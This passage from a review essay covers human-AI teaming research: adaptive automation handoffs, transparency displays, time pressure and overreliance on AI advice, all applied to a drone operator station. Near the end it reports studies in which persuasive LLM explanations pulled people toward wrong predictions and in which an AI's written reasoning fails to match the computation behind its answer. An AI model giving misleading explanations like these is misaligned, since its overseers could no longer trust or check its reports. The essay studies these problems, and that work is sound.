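
In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. The objection about the valve is still persuasive, because automation that helps a crew find a fault should not make them worse at finding it. The experiment therefore hardly tests what happens when the help disappears. But this flaw does not show that experts are vulnerable, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied experts in a realistic simulation with three levels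 of automation and reported support for some of the laboratory findings.

### A middle level, or turns at the controls

Two possible remedies are to give the automation only part of a task and to have the operator and the automation take turns. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, tested both in one experiment. Participants controlled a changing simulation while also watching a gauge. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level took over for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, and participants worked by hand for the rest. The researchers also tested fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

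The level of automation largely determined performance on the main task. Performance was best at a low level, where the person made the decisions and the computer carried them out. Awareness was better at intermediate levels, but this didn't improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time under automation affected workload, and people watched the gauge better as that share grew.

A designer cannot choose the level of automation and the share of time it is used separately and expect to get the benefits of both, because the level that gave the best performance did not do so at the share of time that otherwise worked best. The results are also in some tension with the warning against automation that chooses actions, because awareness was better when the computer helped with decisions than when it only monitored or carried out actions. People may stay more involved when they share a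 decision with the computer than when they hand it over.

The National Academies conclude that intermediate levels of automation improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley's experiment alternated between manual and automated control on a schedule, so it does not show whether a system should return work when it estimates that the operator's attention has dropped.

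### Returning work when attention drops

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) built such a system for air traffic control, the Vigilance and Attention Controller, which they describe in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*. Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events. Unlike most adaptive automation, the system does less when the operator's state gets worse.

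Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions, each with about 100 aircraft. In one session, automation stayed at its highest level and solved conflicts by itself while the controllers monitored. In the other, the system used an EEG cap to estimate vigilance and chose between two levels of automation every five minutes, switching to the lower one if vigilance had mostly been low. At that level, controllers had to accept each arriving aircraft by hand, deal with conflicts themselves, manage a larger area and answer questions about the traffic.

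At the lower level, eye tracking was used to direct attention by highlighting any aircraft that the controller had not looked at during its last 1.5 nautical miles of flight, which is 30 seconds at 180 knots. Eye tracking did not affect the choice of level.

To calibrate the system, each controller first monitored automated traffic for 15 minutes. The researchers assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes, when they asked the controller two questions about the traffic, and low in the last five. A learning algorithm found the differences in brain activity between the two periods and used them to score vigilance from about 0 (low) to 1 (high), averaged over 30 seconds.

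| Measure | Automation always high | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38 | 43 |

The differences in average vigilance, time at low vigilance and eye fixations were statistically significant, but the increase in workload and the differences in mind wandering that controllers reported afterwards were not. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not test the fall over the session for significance. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner with adaptive automation (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence of greater alertness, because at the lower automation level they had to look at each new aircraft to accept it by hand.

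The vigilance score both triggered the change and measured its success, a problem it shares with several earlier results. It may also reflect something other than vigilance. The algorithm learned to distinguish the beginning of a quiet session from its end, and controllers who are clicking and answering questions may have brain activity closer to that seen at the beginning, even if they understand the traffic no better.

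Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure performance because the controllers had almost nothing to do under full automation, yet they write in the abstract that performance measures confirmed the results. Making the automation fail in both sessions would have shown whether higher vigilance helped controllers recover.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment also had no session with randomly timed changes. Without one, the simplest explanation is that doing some work keeps people more alert than doing none, whenever they do it. If so, making the changes on a timer might be enough. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automating whenever feasible may harm people's overall capacity to respond, and a designer can follow that advice without EEG monitoring.

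### Help with catching up

Giving work back to operators keeps them involved, but sometimes they have already lost track and need to catch up quickly. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, studied this problem with a simulation of dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a ship in place using its propellers and thrusters. If the system fails near an oil platform, someone has to take over before the ship drifts into the platform.

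Twenty-two students monitored nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach", as quickly as possible. In half of the 12 scenarios, an unrelated attention test took them away from the display for about two minutes before the alarm. In half of the scenarios with the test and half of those without it, arrows showed which readings had changed significantly and whether they had gone up or down.

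| Measure | No interruption, no arrows | No interruption, arrows | Interruption, no arrows | Interruption, arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80% | 70% | 58% | 78% |
| Time for a correct response | 14.6 s | 14.8 s | 26.4 s | 23.9 s |
| Mental effort (0 to 150) | 49.6 | 52.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 |
| Self-rated awareness | 64.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% | 64.8% |

After an interruption, the arrows reduced mental effort and restored accuracy and self-rated awareness to about the level of people who had never been interrupted. They did not restore speed, and the 2.5 seconds they saved was significant only in a one-sided test. Van der Kleij and colleagues think a delay remained because people have to remember what they were doing and then find out what has changed, and the arrows helped only with the second step.

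Without an interruption, the arrows brought no benefit. Students said afterwards that the arrows annoyed them and gave them more to attend to, and van der Kleij and colleagues report that workload increased. But the increase was only 3 points on a 150-point scale, and they report no separate test of it. Accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, which was not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion attributes the higher workload to students who had been interrupted, but the arrows lowered those students' workload. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the arrows help people who have lost track, but only weak evidence that they burden people who have not.

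The awareness scores come from SART, the self-rating method in which high demand lowers a score, so less effort alone could raise it. But students also rated their understanding higher and responded more accurately, which suggests that their awareness did improve.

An AI partner could easily time this kind of help. If the drone operator spends two minutes on a call with headquarters, the station can record the interruption and, when the operator returns, mark what has changed. It doesn't need to estimate workload or awareness to do this. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest using eye movements as a trigger, because people who are catching up look at more objects and look again at ones they have already seen.

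### Why one workload scale is not enough

Operators with the same workload score can need different help, depending on what they know about the situation. Designers who make a system give and withdraw help based on workload alone are assuming that an operator with a comfortable load also knows what is going on.

| State of the drone operator | Action based on workload alone | Help the operator may need |
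|---|---|---|
| Busy and has lost track | Take work away | Relief, followed by a summary of what changed |
| Busy but knows the situation | Take work away | None while performance holds |
| Idle and has lost track | Return work | A summary before any work comes back |
| Idle but knows the situation | Return work | Perhaps none |

The third row is the most dangerous. Low workload suggests that it is a good time to return drone four to the operator, but the workload scale doesn't measure whether they are ready to control it. After having little to do with the drone for 20 minutes, they may not know that its battery is low or that the wind has changed.

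Replacing workload with a single attention scale would not solve the problem either. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes different eye movements in people who have disengaged from a supervisory task and people whose vigilance has declined. In Di Flumeri and colleagues' experiment, the controllers' estimated vigilance rose while their reported workload stayed much the same or increased slightly, so a system designed only to reduce workload would not have made the change.

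A workload estimate may still be useful for deciding when to take away images. For handing a drone back to the operator, a better guide might be how long ago the operator last checked it and how much has changed since, both of which the station can record. If 12 minutes have passed since the operator looked at drone four, the AI partner could show the drone's battery level, the headwind and any change of route before handing over control. When the operator is busy, the AI partner could keep steering the drone and show only the battery warning.

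## Should the AI take over by itself or ask first, and how much should it show?

When its trigger fires, the AI partner can either take over the image queue immediately (a forced handoff) or offer to take it and wait for the operator to agree (a voluntary handoff). Asking keeps the operator informed, because they have to notice the change to agree to it. But it also adds a decision when the operator is supposedly already too busy.

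Transparency, or how much the AI partner shows of its state, reasons and intentions, involves a similar trade-off. A panel showing that the AI partner requested the queue because 14 images are waiting lets the operator understand the change and perhaps predict the next one, but it also gives the operator more to read.

### When a question costs less than a takeover

Suppose the operator needs *q* seconds to answer a question and *r* seconds to recover from a needless takeover, and that a share *w* of takeovers would be needless. The operator has to answer every question but recover only from the needless takeovers, so asking takes less of their time when:

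*q* < *w* × *r*

For the detector described earlier, with a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent, 61 percent of interventions were needless. If recovering from a needless intervention takes 30 seconds, asking first is better as long as the operator can answer within about 18 seconds. If only 5 percent of interventions are needless, as might be true of a trigger based on battery charge, the time limit for answering falls to 1.5 seconds, which is barely enough to read the question.

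This calculation assumes that the operator always answers correctly and that help can wait for the answer. It also leaves out any awareness the operator gains by making the decision. Even so, it shows why a designer might reasonably let a system take over to prevent a collision but require it to ask before acting on a workload estimate.

### Four sessions with Army aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, November 2025) tested both choices in one experiment. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation. They kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever one of four lights came on, moved fuel between tanks, and retuned radios when they heard their own call sign.

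An automated system could take over any of these tasks. The researchers set it to score about 80 out of 100 (85 for the joystick task), about the same as a novice or slightly better. They chose this level so that automating everything would not always be the best choice.

The trigger relied on calculated load scores instead of sensors. The researchers used IMPRINT, the Army program that predicts load from tasks, to calculate a score for each of 192 task combinations. During a session, the system used these scores to track load over the previous ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. When load rose above a "red line", the system selected the task whose removal would help most. When load fell below a "green line", it selected a task to give back. Vogl and colleagues do not report the value of either line.

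This approach avoids noisy body signals, so the experiment could focus on the handoffs. It also means the results don't show whether the aviators were overloaded when the system stepped in.

In the forced sessions, the system switched automation on and off by itself, and the aviators could not overrule it. In the voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviators decided whether to follow the suggestion. One forced and one voluntary session also had a panel that displayed the estimated load and the two thresholds and let aviators adjust some of the system's decision rules. Without the panel, they saw only the switches.

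Each session lasted ten minutes, and their order varied between aviators. The aviators rated their workload from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds and filled in the NASA-TLX afterwards. A chest strap and an eye tracker recorded physiological signals during the sessions. The simulation also froze for SAGAT questions about their situation awareness, scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, panel |
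|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during the task | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for monitoring lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score for radio calls | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |

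Higher values are better for the last three measures. Vogl and colleagues print them with a minus sign, so that a higher number always means a higher workload.

### What asking changed

Aviators understood the situation better when handoffs were voluntary, scoring 0.85 and 0.82 on comprehension, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when they were forced. But they scored lower on perception with voluntary handoffs, and both differences were statistically significant. Deciding about handoffs may have made them think about the overall state of the tasks and pay less attention to details such as the lights.

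The result for comprehension is less impressive given that a sample question from Vogl and colleagues asked which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round. Aviators who had pressed the switches themselves had an obvious advantage, and anyone who had ignored every suggestion could answer "none". Some may have ignored them all, since automation was on for an average of only 15 percent of the time in one voluntary session and 9 percent in the other, with wide differences between aviators.

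Knowing what the automation has been doing is still valuable. But a pilot can remember a handoff without understanding the fuel system any better, and the paper does not report results for individual questions.

Neither workload rating differed significantly between forced and voluntary handoffs, so the extra decisions had no detectable effect on the workload aviators felt, at least on average over ten minutes. The decisions could still have caused a few difficult seconds after each suggestion. The researchers do not report the comparison needed to check this, which is performance just before and just after each handoff.

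Average workload, as measured by IMPRINT, did not differ significantly between forced and voluntary handoffs. But it varied five to seven times as much between aviators in the voluntary sessions, presumably because some accepted far more suggestions than others. A designer who lets operators refuse help therefore can't promise that every operator's workload will stay within a set range.

Aviators also scored much higher on radio calls with voluntary handoffs. They may have chosen to automate the task they found hardest, which would be an advantage of asking first. However, the automation itself scored about 80 on radio calls, and Vogl and colleagues do not state whether the aviators' scores include periods when it was doing the task. If they do, the higher scores may only mean that the automation did more of the radio work.

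The researchers also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust. Answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly, so this conclusion rests mainly on eye tracking. With voluntary handoffs, aviators spent 12 to 14 percent of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 18 and 33 percent with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as more trust, but it is also one of the ways operators fall out of the loop. Operators should probably watch automation that performs about as well as a novice.

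### Did showing the reasoning help or hurt?

The researchers expected transparency to reduce workload and improve awareness, but in their summary they report that it raised workload and impaired multitasking and monitoring. They also report that hiding the system's reasoning improved comprehension and projection. They therefore recommend voluntary handoffs without the panel as the default for Army aircraft. However, their averages support only the claim about comprehension.

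Projection scores were 0.72 and 0.54 with the panel and 0.21 and 0.36 without it. The panel had a statistically significant effect on only two of the ten workload measures: it improved multitasking efficiency and the average score for monitoring lights. Aviators did not rate their workload significantly higher with the panel.

Mislabeled columns could not explain the conflict. If someone had swapped the labels for the sessions with and without the panel, hiding the reasoning would have improved projection but reduced comprehension, so the claim that it improved both would still be wrong.

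A more likely explanation is that the researchers misread their reversed scores. Their formula combined the workload measures to distinguish sessions with the panel from those without it. It gave efficiency and monitoring positive weights, and sessions without the panel got higher totals, which the researchers interpreted as better efficiency. If the formula used the reversed scores, as the averages suggest, a higher total meant worse efficiency. The corresponding formula for awareness gave projection a negative weight, so its higher totals for sessions without the panel are consistent with worse projection.

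The test behind the claim about overall workload is also hard to interpret. The researchers first used principal components analysis, which summarizes measures that vary together, to condense the ten measures into seven components. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so a high value can mean either more or less workload. Unless the researchers aligned the signs, which they do not describe doing, the test can show that the sessions differed but not which had the higher workload.

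Their discussion does not resolve the conflict. They repeat the claims from the summary there, but in the conclusion they credit transparency with "supporting projection" and, in the next sentence, credit hidden reasoning with more stable benefits for projection.

The panel's large advantage in projection is also doubtful. One sample question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which tests whether aviators were following the experiment's schedule more than whether they could foresee a fuel problem.

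The spread of scores also differs oddly between sessions. In the forced session without the panel, the average was 0.21 and the standard deviation 0.41, about the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Nearly every aviator must therefore have scored either 0 or 1. Five scores of 1 and 19 of 0, for example, would match the figures exactly. In the other sessions, the standard deviation was between 0.14 and 0.24, so many aviators must have scored between 0 and 1. The questions or the scoring probably differed between sessions, which could account for some of the gap.

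The experiment therefore provides little support for hiding the system's reasoning. The panel's clearest drawback was lower comprehension, mostly with forced handoffs, where the score fell from 0.70 to 0.57, compared with 0.85 to 0.82 for voluntary handoffs. If anything, the averages favor voluntary handoffs with the panel. That combination had the best multitasking and radio scores and the lowest NASA-TLX rating, although the rating difference was not significant.

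### Explaining advice

Most other recent experiments on transparency concern advice instead of handoffs. Several Australian studies use the same task, in which participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Software recommends one, but is sometimes wrong because it has left out a factor such as a thunderstorm or miscalculated its effect. A more transparent display shows which factors the software included and how they changed each vehicle's score.

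In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people up to a minute for each decision. With the more transparent display, people decided faster and more accurately and reported less workload. People tended to reject correct advice more often when the software was reliable only 65 percent of the time, and transparency eliminated that increase. But when the software was reliable 90 percent of the time, transparency did not stop people from accepting its occasional bad advice.

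Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and found a similar pattern. Transparency made decisions faster and more accurate and reduced workload, but it also made people more inclined to agree with the software. Accuracy improved because people accepted more good advice, but they rejected bad advice no more often. That is a serious limitation for the drone station, where part of the operator's job is to catch the AI partner's mistakes.

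The effects of transparency vary across studies. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes research in which transparency improved both the acceptance of correct proposals and the rejection of incorrect ones. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. With more transparency, they checked less often and their decisions were no more accurate. An explanation can apparently make people feel they no longer need to check.

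The effect of an explanation also depends on whether a recommendation comes with it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, separated the extra information from the recommendation. The extra information made decisions faster and reduced workload. It improved the decisions themselves only when people also had a recommendation, even though they seemed to study the information more closely without one.

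Some added information and prompts did not help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, information about the automation's confidence did not make people use its advice more accurately. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message when they trusted the software too much or too little. It told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but their accuracy did not improve.

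These results do not transfer directly to handoffs. In the vehicle task, the explanation is about a decision the person is already making. The Army panel showed the reasons for changing who did the work, which gave aviators something else to think about. A drone operator could benefit from seeing why the AI partner labeled a boat as the target, but gain little from a graph of their own estimated workload.

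### The time it takes to read

Explaining an AI's reasoning can improve people's awareness but also slow them down. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Across 16 traffic situations, more transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their reported mental workload. But they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning. The researchers therefore advise caution about using transparency in time-critical work.

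Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle. Transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from having less time, so a designer can't assume that an explanation will make up for a late warning.

Navigators may also become more passive. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested several layers of information. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency toward passive decision-making.

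### Showing reasons only on request

For these reasons, a designer might show an explanation only when the operator wants it, as Vogl and colleagues also suggest. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, using software whose recommendation was correct 80 percent of the time. Participants could request the more transparent display for any mission. It appeared immediately and added little clutter to the screen, but they requested it for only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second.

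Letting people request the extra information did not make them use the advice more accurately than giving them either display all the time. The researchers had hoped that people who asked for the information would study it more carefully. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never requested it. In the first, people requested it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

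Choosing the display may also take effort. Participants in the first experiment reported higher workload when they could choose, but those in the second did not. An operator in a rush might leave an explanation closed or ignore a suggested handoff because each requires a decision before it helps.

The drone station could reduce this problem by always showing a few words about each handoff, such as "AI has image queue: 14 waiting", and showing the detailed calculation only when the operator presses a button. The operator would then know who was doing the task without having to ask. No experiment described here tested that combination.

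### Do operators under stress still choose well?

The main argument for letting the system decide is that overloaded operators may not ask for help. In the 2012 experiment mentioned earlier, Jürgen Sauer and colleagues also tested operator choice under stress. Their 36 participants ran a simulated, highly automated industrial process in a four-hour session, during which they were exposed to loud noise. Participants either controlled the automation themselves or had automation that responded to events or to their own performance.

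None of the three was clearly best for performance, but people who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and were more confident, as Johnson also notes. Letting operators choose therefore worked about as well as letting the system choose, and it did not require estimating when someone needed help.

In a related experiment with 60 people, Sauer and colleagues compared three ways of leaving the decision to the operator, which they called free, prompted and forced choice. All three reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Forced choice had a marginal advantage, but this does not favor forced handoffs, because the operators still controlled the automation.

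These experiments are evidence against the idea that operators under stress can't manage their own automation. But participants had three or four hours of training, and loud noise is different from a sudden rush of work. People can get used to noise and still have time to press a switch, while a drone operator with several urgent images and a failing battery may not have that time.

### When the AI partner should not wait

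If the AI has to ask first, a pilot who has lost consciousness can't approve the handoff, and one who is badly disoriented may refuse a takeover that would save the aircraft. In their earlier review, Vogl and colleagues argue that automation that switches on rapidly when a pilot is compromised would probably save lives and aircraft. The US Air Force's system for preventing crashes into the ground, described earlier, already takes control in an emergency.

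The Army experiment is not evidence against such systems. Its aviators were alert, and the automation took over because a model predicted a few busy seconds, not because anyone was in danger. Vogl and colleagues recommend keeping forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision or loss of control. They also want the system to give a clear reason and let the crew take control back quickly.

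A system can also take a middle course between asking and taking over, by announcing what it is about to do and giving the operator a short time to stop it. The air traffic control assistant described earlier does this in its "strong" mode. The main difference from asking is that the system acts if the operator does not respond, whereas a system that needs approval would do nothing and leave the operator without help.

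An operator who doesn't respond may have decided against the change, missed the message or collapsed, so the designer has to decide whether it would do less harm to act against the operator's wishes or to fail to act when the operator would have agreed. If drone four is about to pass the last point from which it can get home, the AI partner could announce that it will turn the drone around in 20 seconds unless the operator cancels. An operator who knows that headquarters needs the drone to stay can cancel, and if nobody responds, the drone still gets home.

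If the operator doesn't respond to the AI partner's offer to take over the image queue, the AI partner should usually leave the queue with them. The images wait a little longer, and the AI partner can ask again. An operator who doesn't notice a takeover may assume they have seen every boat when the AI partner has been sorting the images for the last five minutes.

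## What changes when there is little time to decide?

An operator who has 20 seconds to cancel a takeover is in control only if that is enough time to see what is happening and form a view. Time pressure reduces the time available and also changes how people use it.

### Fewer looks and simpler rules

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews how time pressure affects people's decisions. In one model the paper draws on, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. Under time pressure people lower the threshold, so they decide sooner and make more mistakes. Their attention narrows to whatever stands out most, they consider fewer alternatives, and they hold on more firmly to their first choice. Stress can cause these changes even when people only expect to run short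 of time.

As an invented example, suppose the drone operator has a 70 percent chance of labeling a boat correctly from one look, and goes with the majority when taking several independent looks. Three looks raise the chance to 78 percent and five raise it to 84 percent. Taking one look instead of five therefore saves most of the time but lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else is waiting. Experienced operators can do better than this because they know where to look first. Neerincx and colleagues note that experts often develop shortcuts that work well under uncertainty.

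Time pressure seems to make people miss targets more often than it makes them report targets that aren't there. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants were right 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points on bags that contained a target and by 4.0 points on bags that did not. An automated aid didn't make up for this, as participants were slightly less accurate with it (86.3 percent) than without it (88.3 percent). In the drone station, time pressure would probably lead to more missed boats than false sightings, and missed boats are harder to notice afterwards.

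### Leaning on the advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested how time pressure changes people's use of AI advice. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one worth half a point 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent.

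In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw no clock, while others saw the time left in the session and a second timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. Nothing happened when the second timer ran out, except that its digits turned red. Some participants got the advice together with the puzzle, some got it only after giving a first answer, and some got none. (Another group got a random mix.)

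| | Score per puzzle, no clock | Score per puzzle, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Poor advice followed, no clock | Poor advice followed, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who got the advice immediately followed far more of the poor recommendations. Their scores hardly fell, because most of the advice was good and following it saved time, while people without advice lost 15 points out of 100. Judging from the averages, someone with immediate advice would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes under time pressure, compared with 17 for someone who answered first and 14 for someone with no advice. Relying on a mostly correct AI is sensible when there is always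 another puzzle to solve, but much less so when one wrong answer can lose a drone.

Some people relied on the AI far more than others, and how much they relied on it in the first half of the session predicted how much they did in the second. In an exploratory analysis of the group that received mixed advice, making the heavier users answer before seeing the AI's advice raised their accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55 to 70 percent. It slowed everyone else down and had little other effect on them.

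An earlier experiment with 159 people switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under time pressure, they continued to work quickly after it was removed, and the increase in overreliance was not significant. A drone operator might similarly keep hurrying during the quiet half hour after a rush.

Professionals also gave advice more weight under a deadline, though the effect was small. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. For half of the images they had ten seconds. Without the AI, the deadline raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With it, the error was 11.7 points without a deadline and 12.2 with one. The researchers measured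 reliance as:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

A value of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the deadline, a statistically significant difference. But the formula also counts ordinary inconsistency as reliance. Suppose an expert first estimates 30 percent, ignores the AI's estimate of 50, and arrives at 36 on a hurried second look. The formula gives 6 / (14 + 6) = 0.3, when it should give 0. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, and nobody in the experiment made both estimates without the AI, so some of the increase may be noise.

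Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert moved from the right side of a medically important threshold, 25 percent tumor cells, to the wrong side in agreement with a mistaken AI. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7 percent) with the deadline and in the same number without it. The average error in these cases was larger under the deadline, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but each average rests on only 19 cases. The 7 percent understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. Over the whole experiment, experts followed the AI across the threshold in the wrong direction 38 times and in the right direction 29 times, even though its advice reduced their average error.

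Deadlines don't always increase reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that they do "robust", and uses it to check a new measure of reliance. The check is whether programmers given one hour score higher than those given four. Rosbach and colleagues describe the same literature as mixed. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice, and usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider.

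The timing of the advice may explain much of the disagreement. Hurried people take advice that arrives with the problem because it saves them work. Once they have decided, considering advice adds work, so they ignore it. On this account, a drone operator in a rush would accept the AI partner's label for a new image but ignore its objection to a label the operator had already entered.

Deadlines can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure used correct advice less and were less likely to stand by their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. A system that recorded only how often its operator agreed with it could miss this, because the first error lowers the rate of agreement and the second raises it.

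### A budget in seconds

Asking for consent protects against a bad intervention only if the operator has time to judge the request. The time for that judgement is what remains after everything else:

time to check = time until the deadline − (measuring + confirming + displaying + noticing + reading + answering)

Suppose drone four must turn back within 60 seconds, and the operator needs 15 seconds to compare its battery with the headwind and check whether headquarters needs it to stay. The table gives invented times for three designs. In the first two, the AI partner offers to turn the drone around after two sensor readings indicate that the operator is overloaded. In the third, it makes the offer when the battery reaches a set level. The operator reads four words a second.

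| Seconds spent | Workload trigger, 60-word briefing | Workload trigger, 20-word message | Battery trigger, 20-word message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Confirming with a second reading | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Deciding and displaying the offer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator notices it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Operator reads it | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Operator answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **62** | **52** | **12** |
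| **Left for checking** | **None** | **8** | **48** |

With the briefing, the deadline passes before the operator can answer. The shorter message gives the operator time to press "yes", but eight seconds is too short to check the offer, so consent is a formality. If the operator always accepts, the result is the same as if the system had acted without asking, except that it comes later. The record would still show that a person had approved the turn.

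A faster AI would hardly help, because the AI takes only two seconds to decide. Measuring the operator takes most of the time, and skipping the second reading would save 20 seconds but cause more false alarms. Time is shortest when the estimate of overload is correct, because an overloaded operator will take longer than four seconds to notice a message.

### When the advice comes in sentences

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give advice that fits the situation and answer questions about it. But operators have to read that advice, and they can't watch a map while reading.

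Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, measured this with an eye tracker. Thirteen people searched simulated rooms for victims, collecting keys and avoiding fire, in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. In two sessions they could request guidance from a language model with a keypress, and in the other they had no help. The guidance was either a single sentence or a briefing of three or four sentences.

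With the model available, participants rescued more victims per step and earned more points. They did not rescue significantly more victims in total, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial gain or loss. They looked less at the rooms and more at the chat window. The share of time spent looking at the rooms apparently fell by about 18 percentage points for people the researchers called novices and by about 7 for those they called experts. The researchers conclude that experts kept checking the advice against what they could see.

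Oveisi and Manjunatha sorted the 13 participants into two groups by their scores on tests of visual search and of tracking moving objects, so the experts didn't need to know anything about rescue work. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect visual skill more than a habit of verification, and training would not necessarily produce that difference.

It is also hard to attribute the higher scores to the advice. Each request for advice showed participants the victims' health for five seconds. They could not otherwise see this information, and they lost 20 points for picking up a dead victim. Showing the victims' health without any advice might have improved the scores just as much.

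For urgent work, the most important detail is that victims lost health with each step the participant took, so standing still to read used up part of the 15-minute session but killed nobody. In real urgent work, the situation can get worse during the reading itself, as when a drone's battery keeps draining while its operator reads. The experiment is therefore good evidence that chat draws the eyes away from the task, but it probably understates the harm this does when time is short. The published analysis also pools the short and long messages, so it cannot show whether one sentence would have been better than four.

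Longer explanations may not improve decisions even when there is time for them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow an AI's predictions more often, but largely when the predictions were wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so the full delay was longer than they measured.

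### Letting the submarine estimate the load

The problem gets worse when the machine produces text continuously. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine technician who helps track nearby vessels and plan weapons while also watching a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand networked devices. An AI investigates each anomaly and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review, but it writes faster than anyone could read. The written steps often don't match the computation that produced the answer, so even careful reading may not reveal a mistake.

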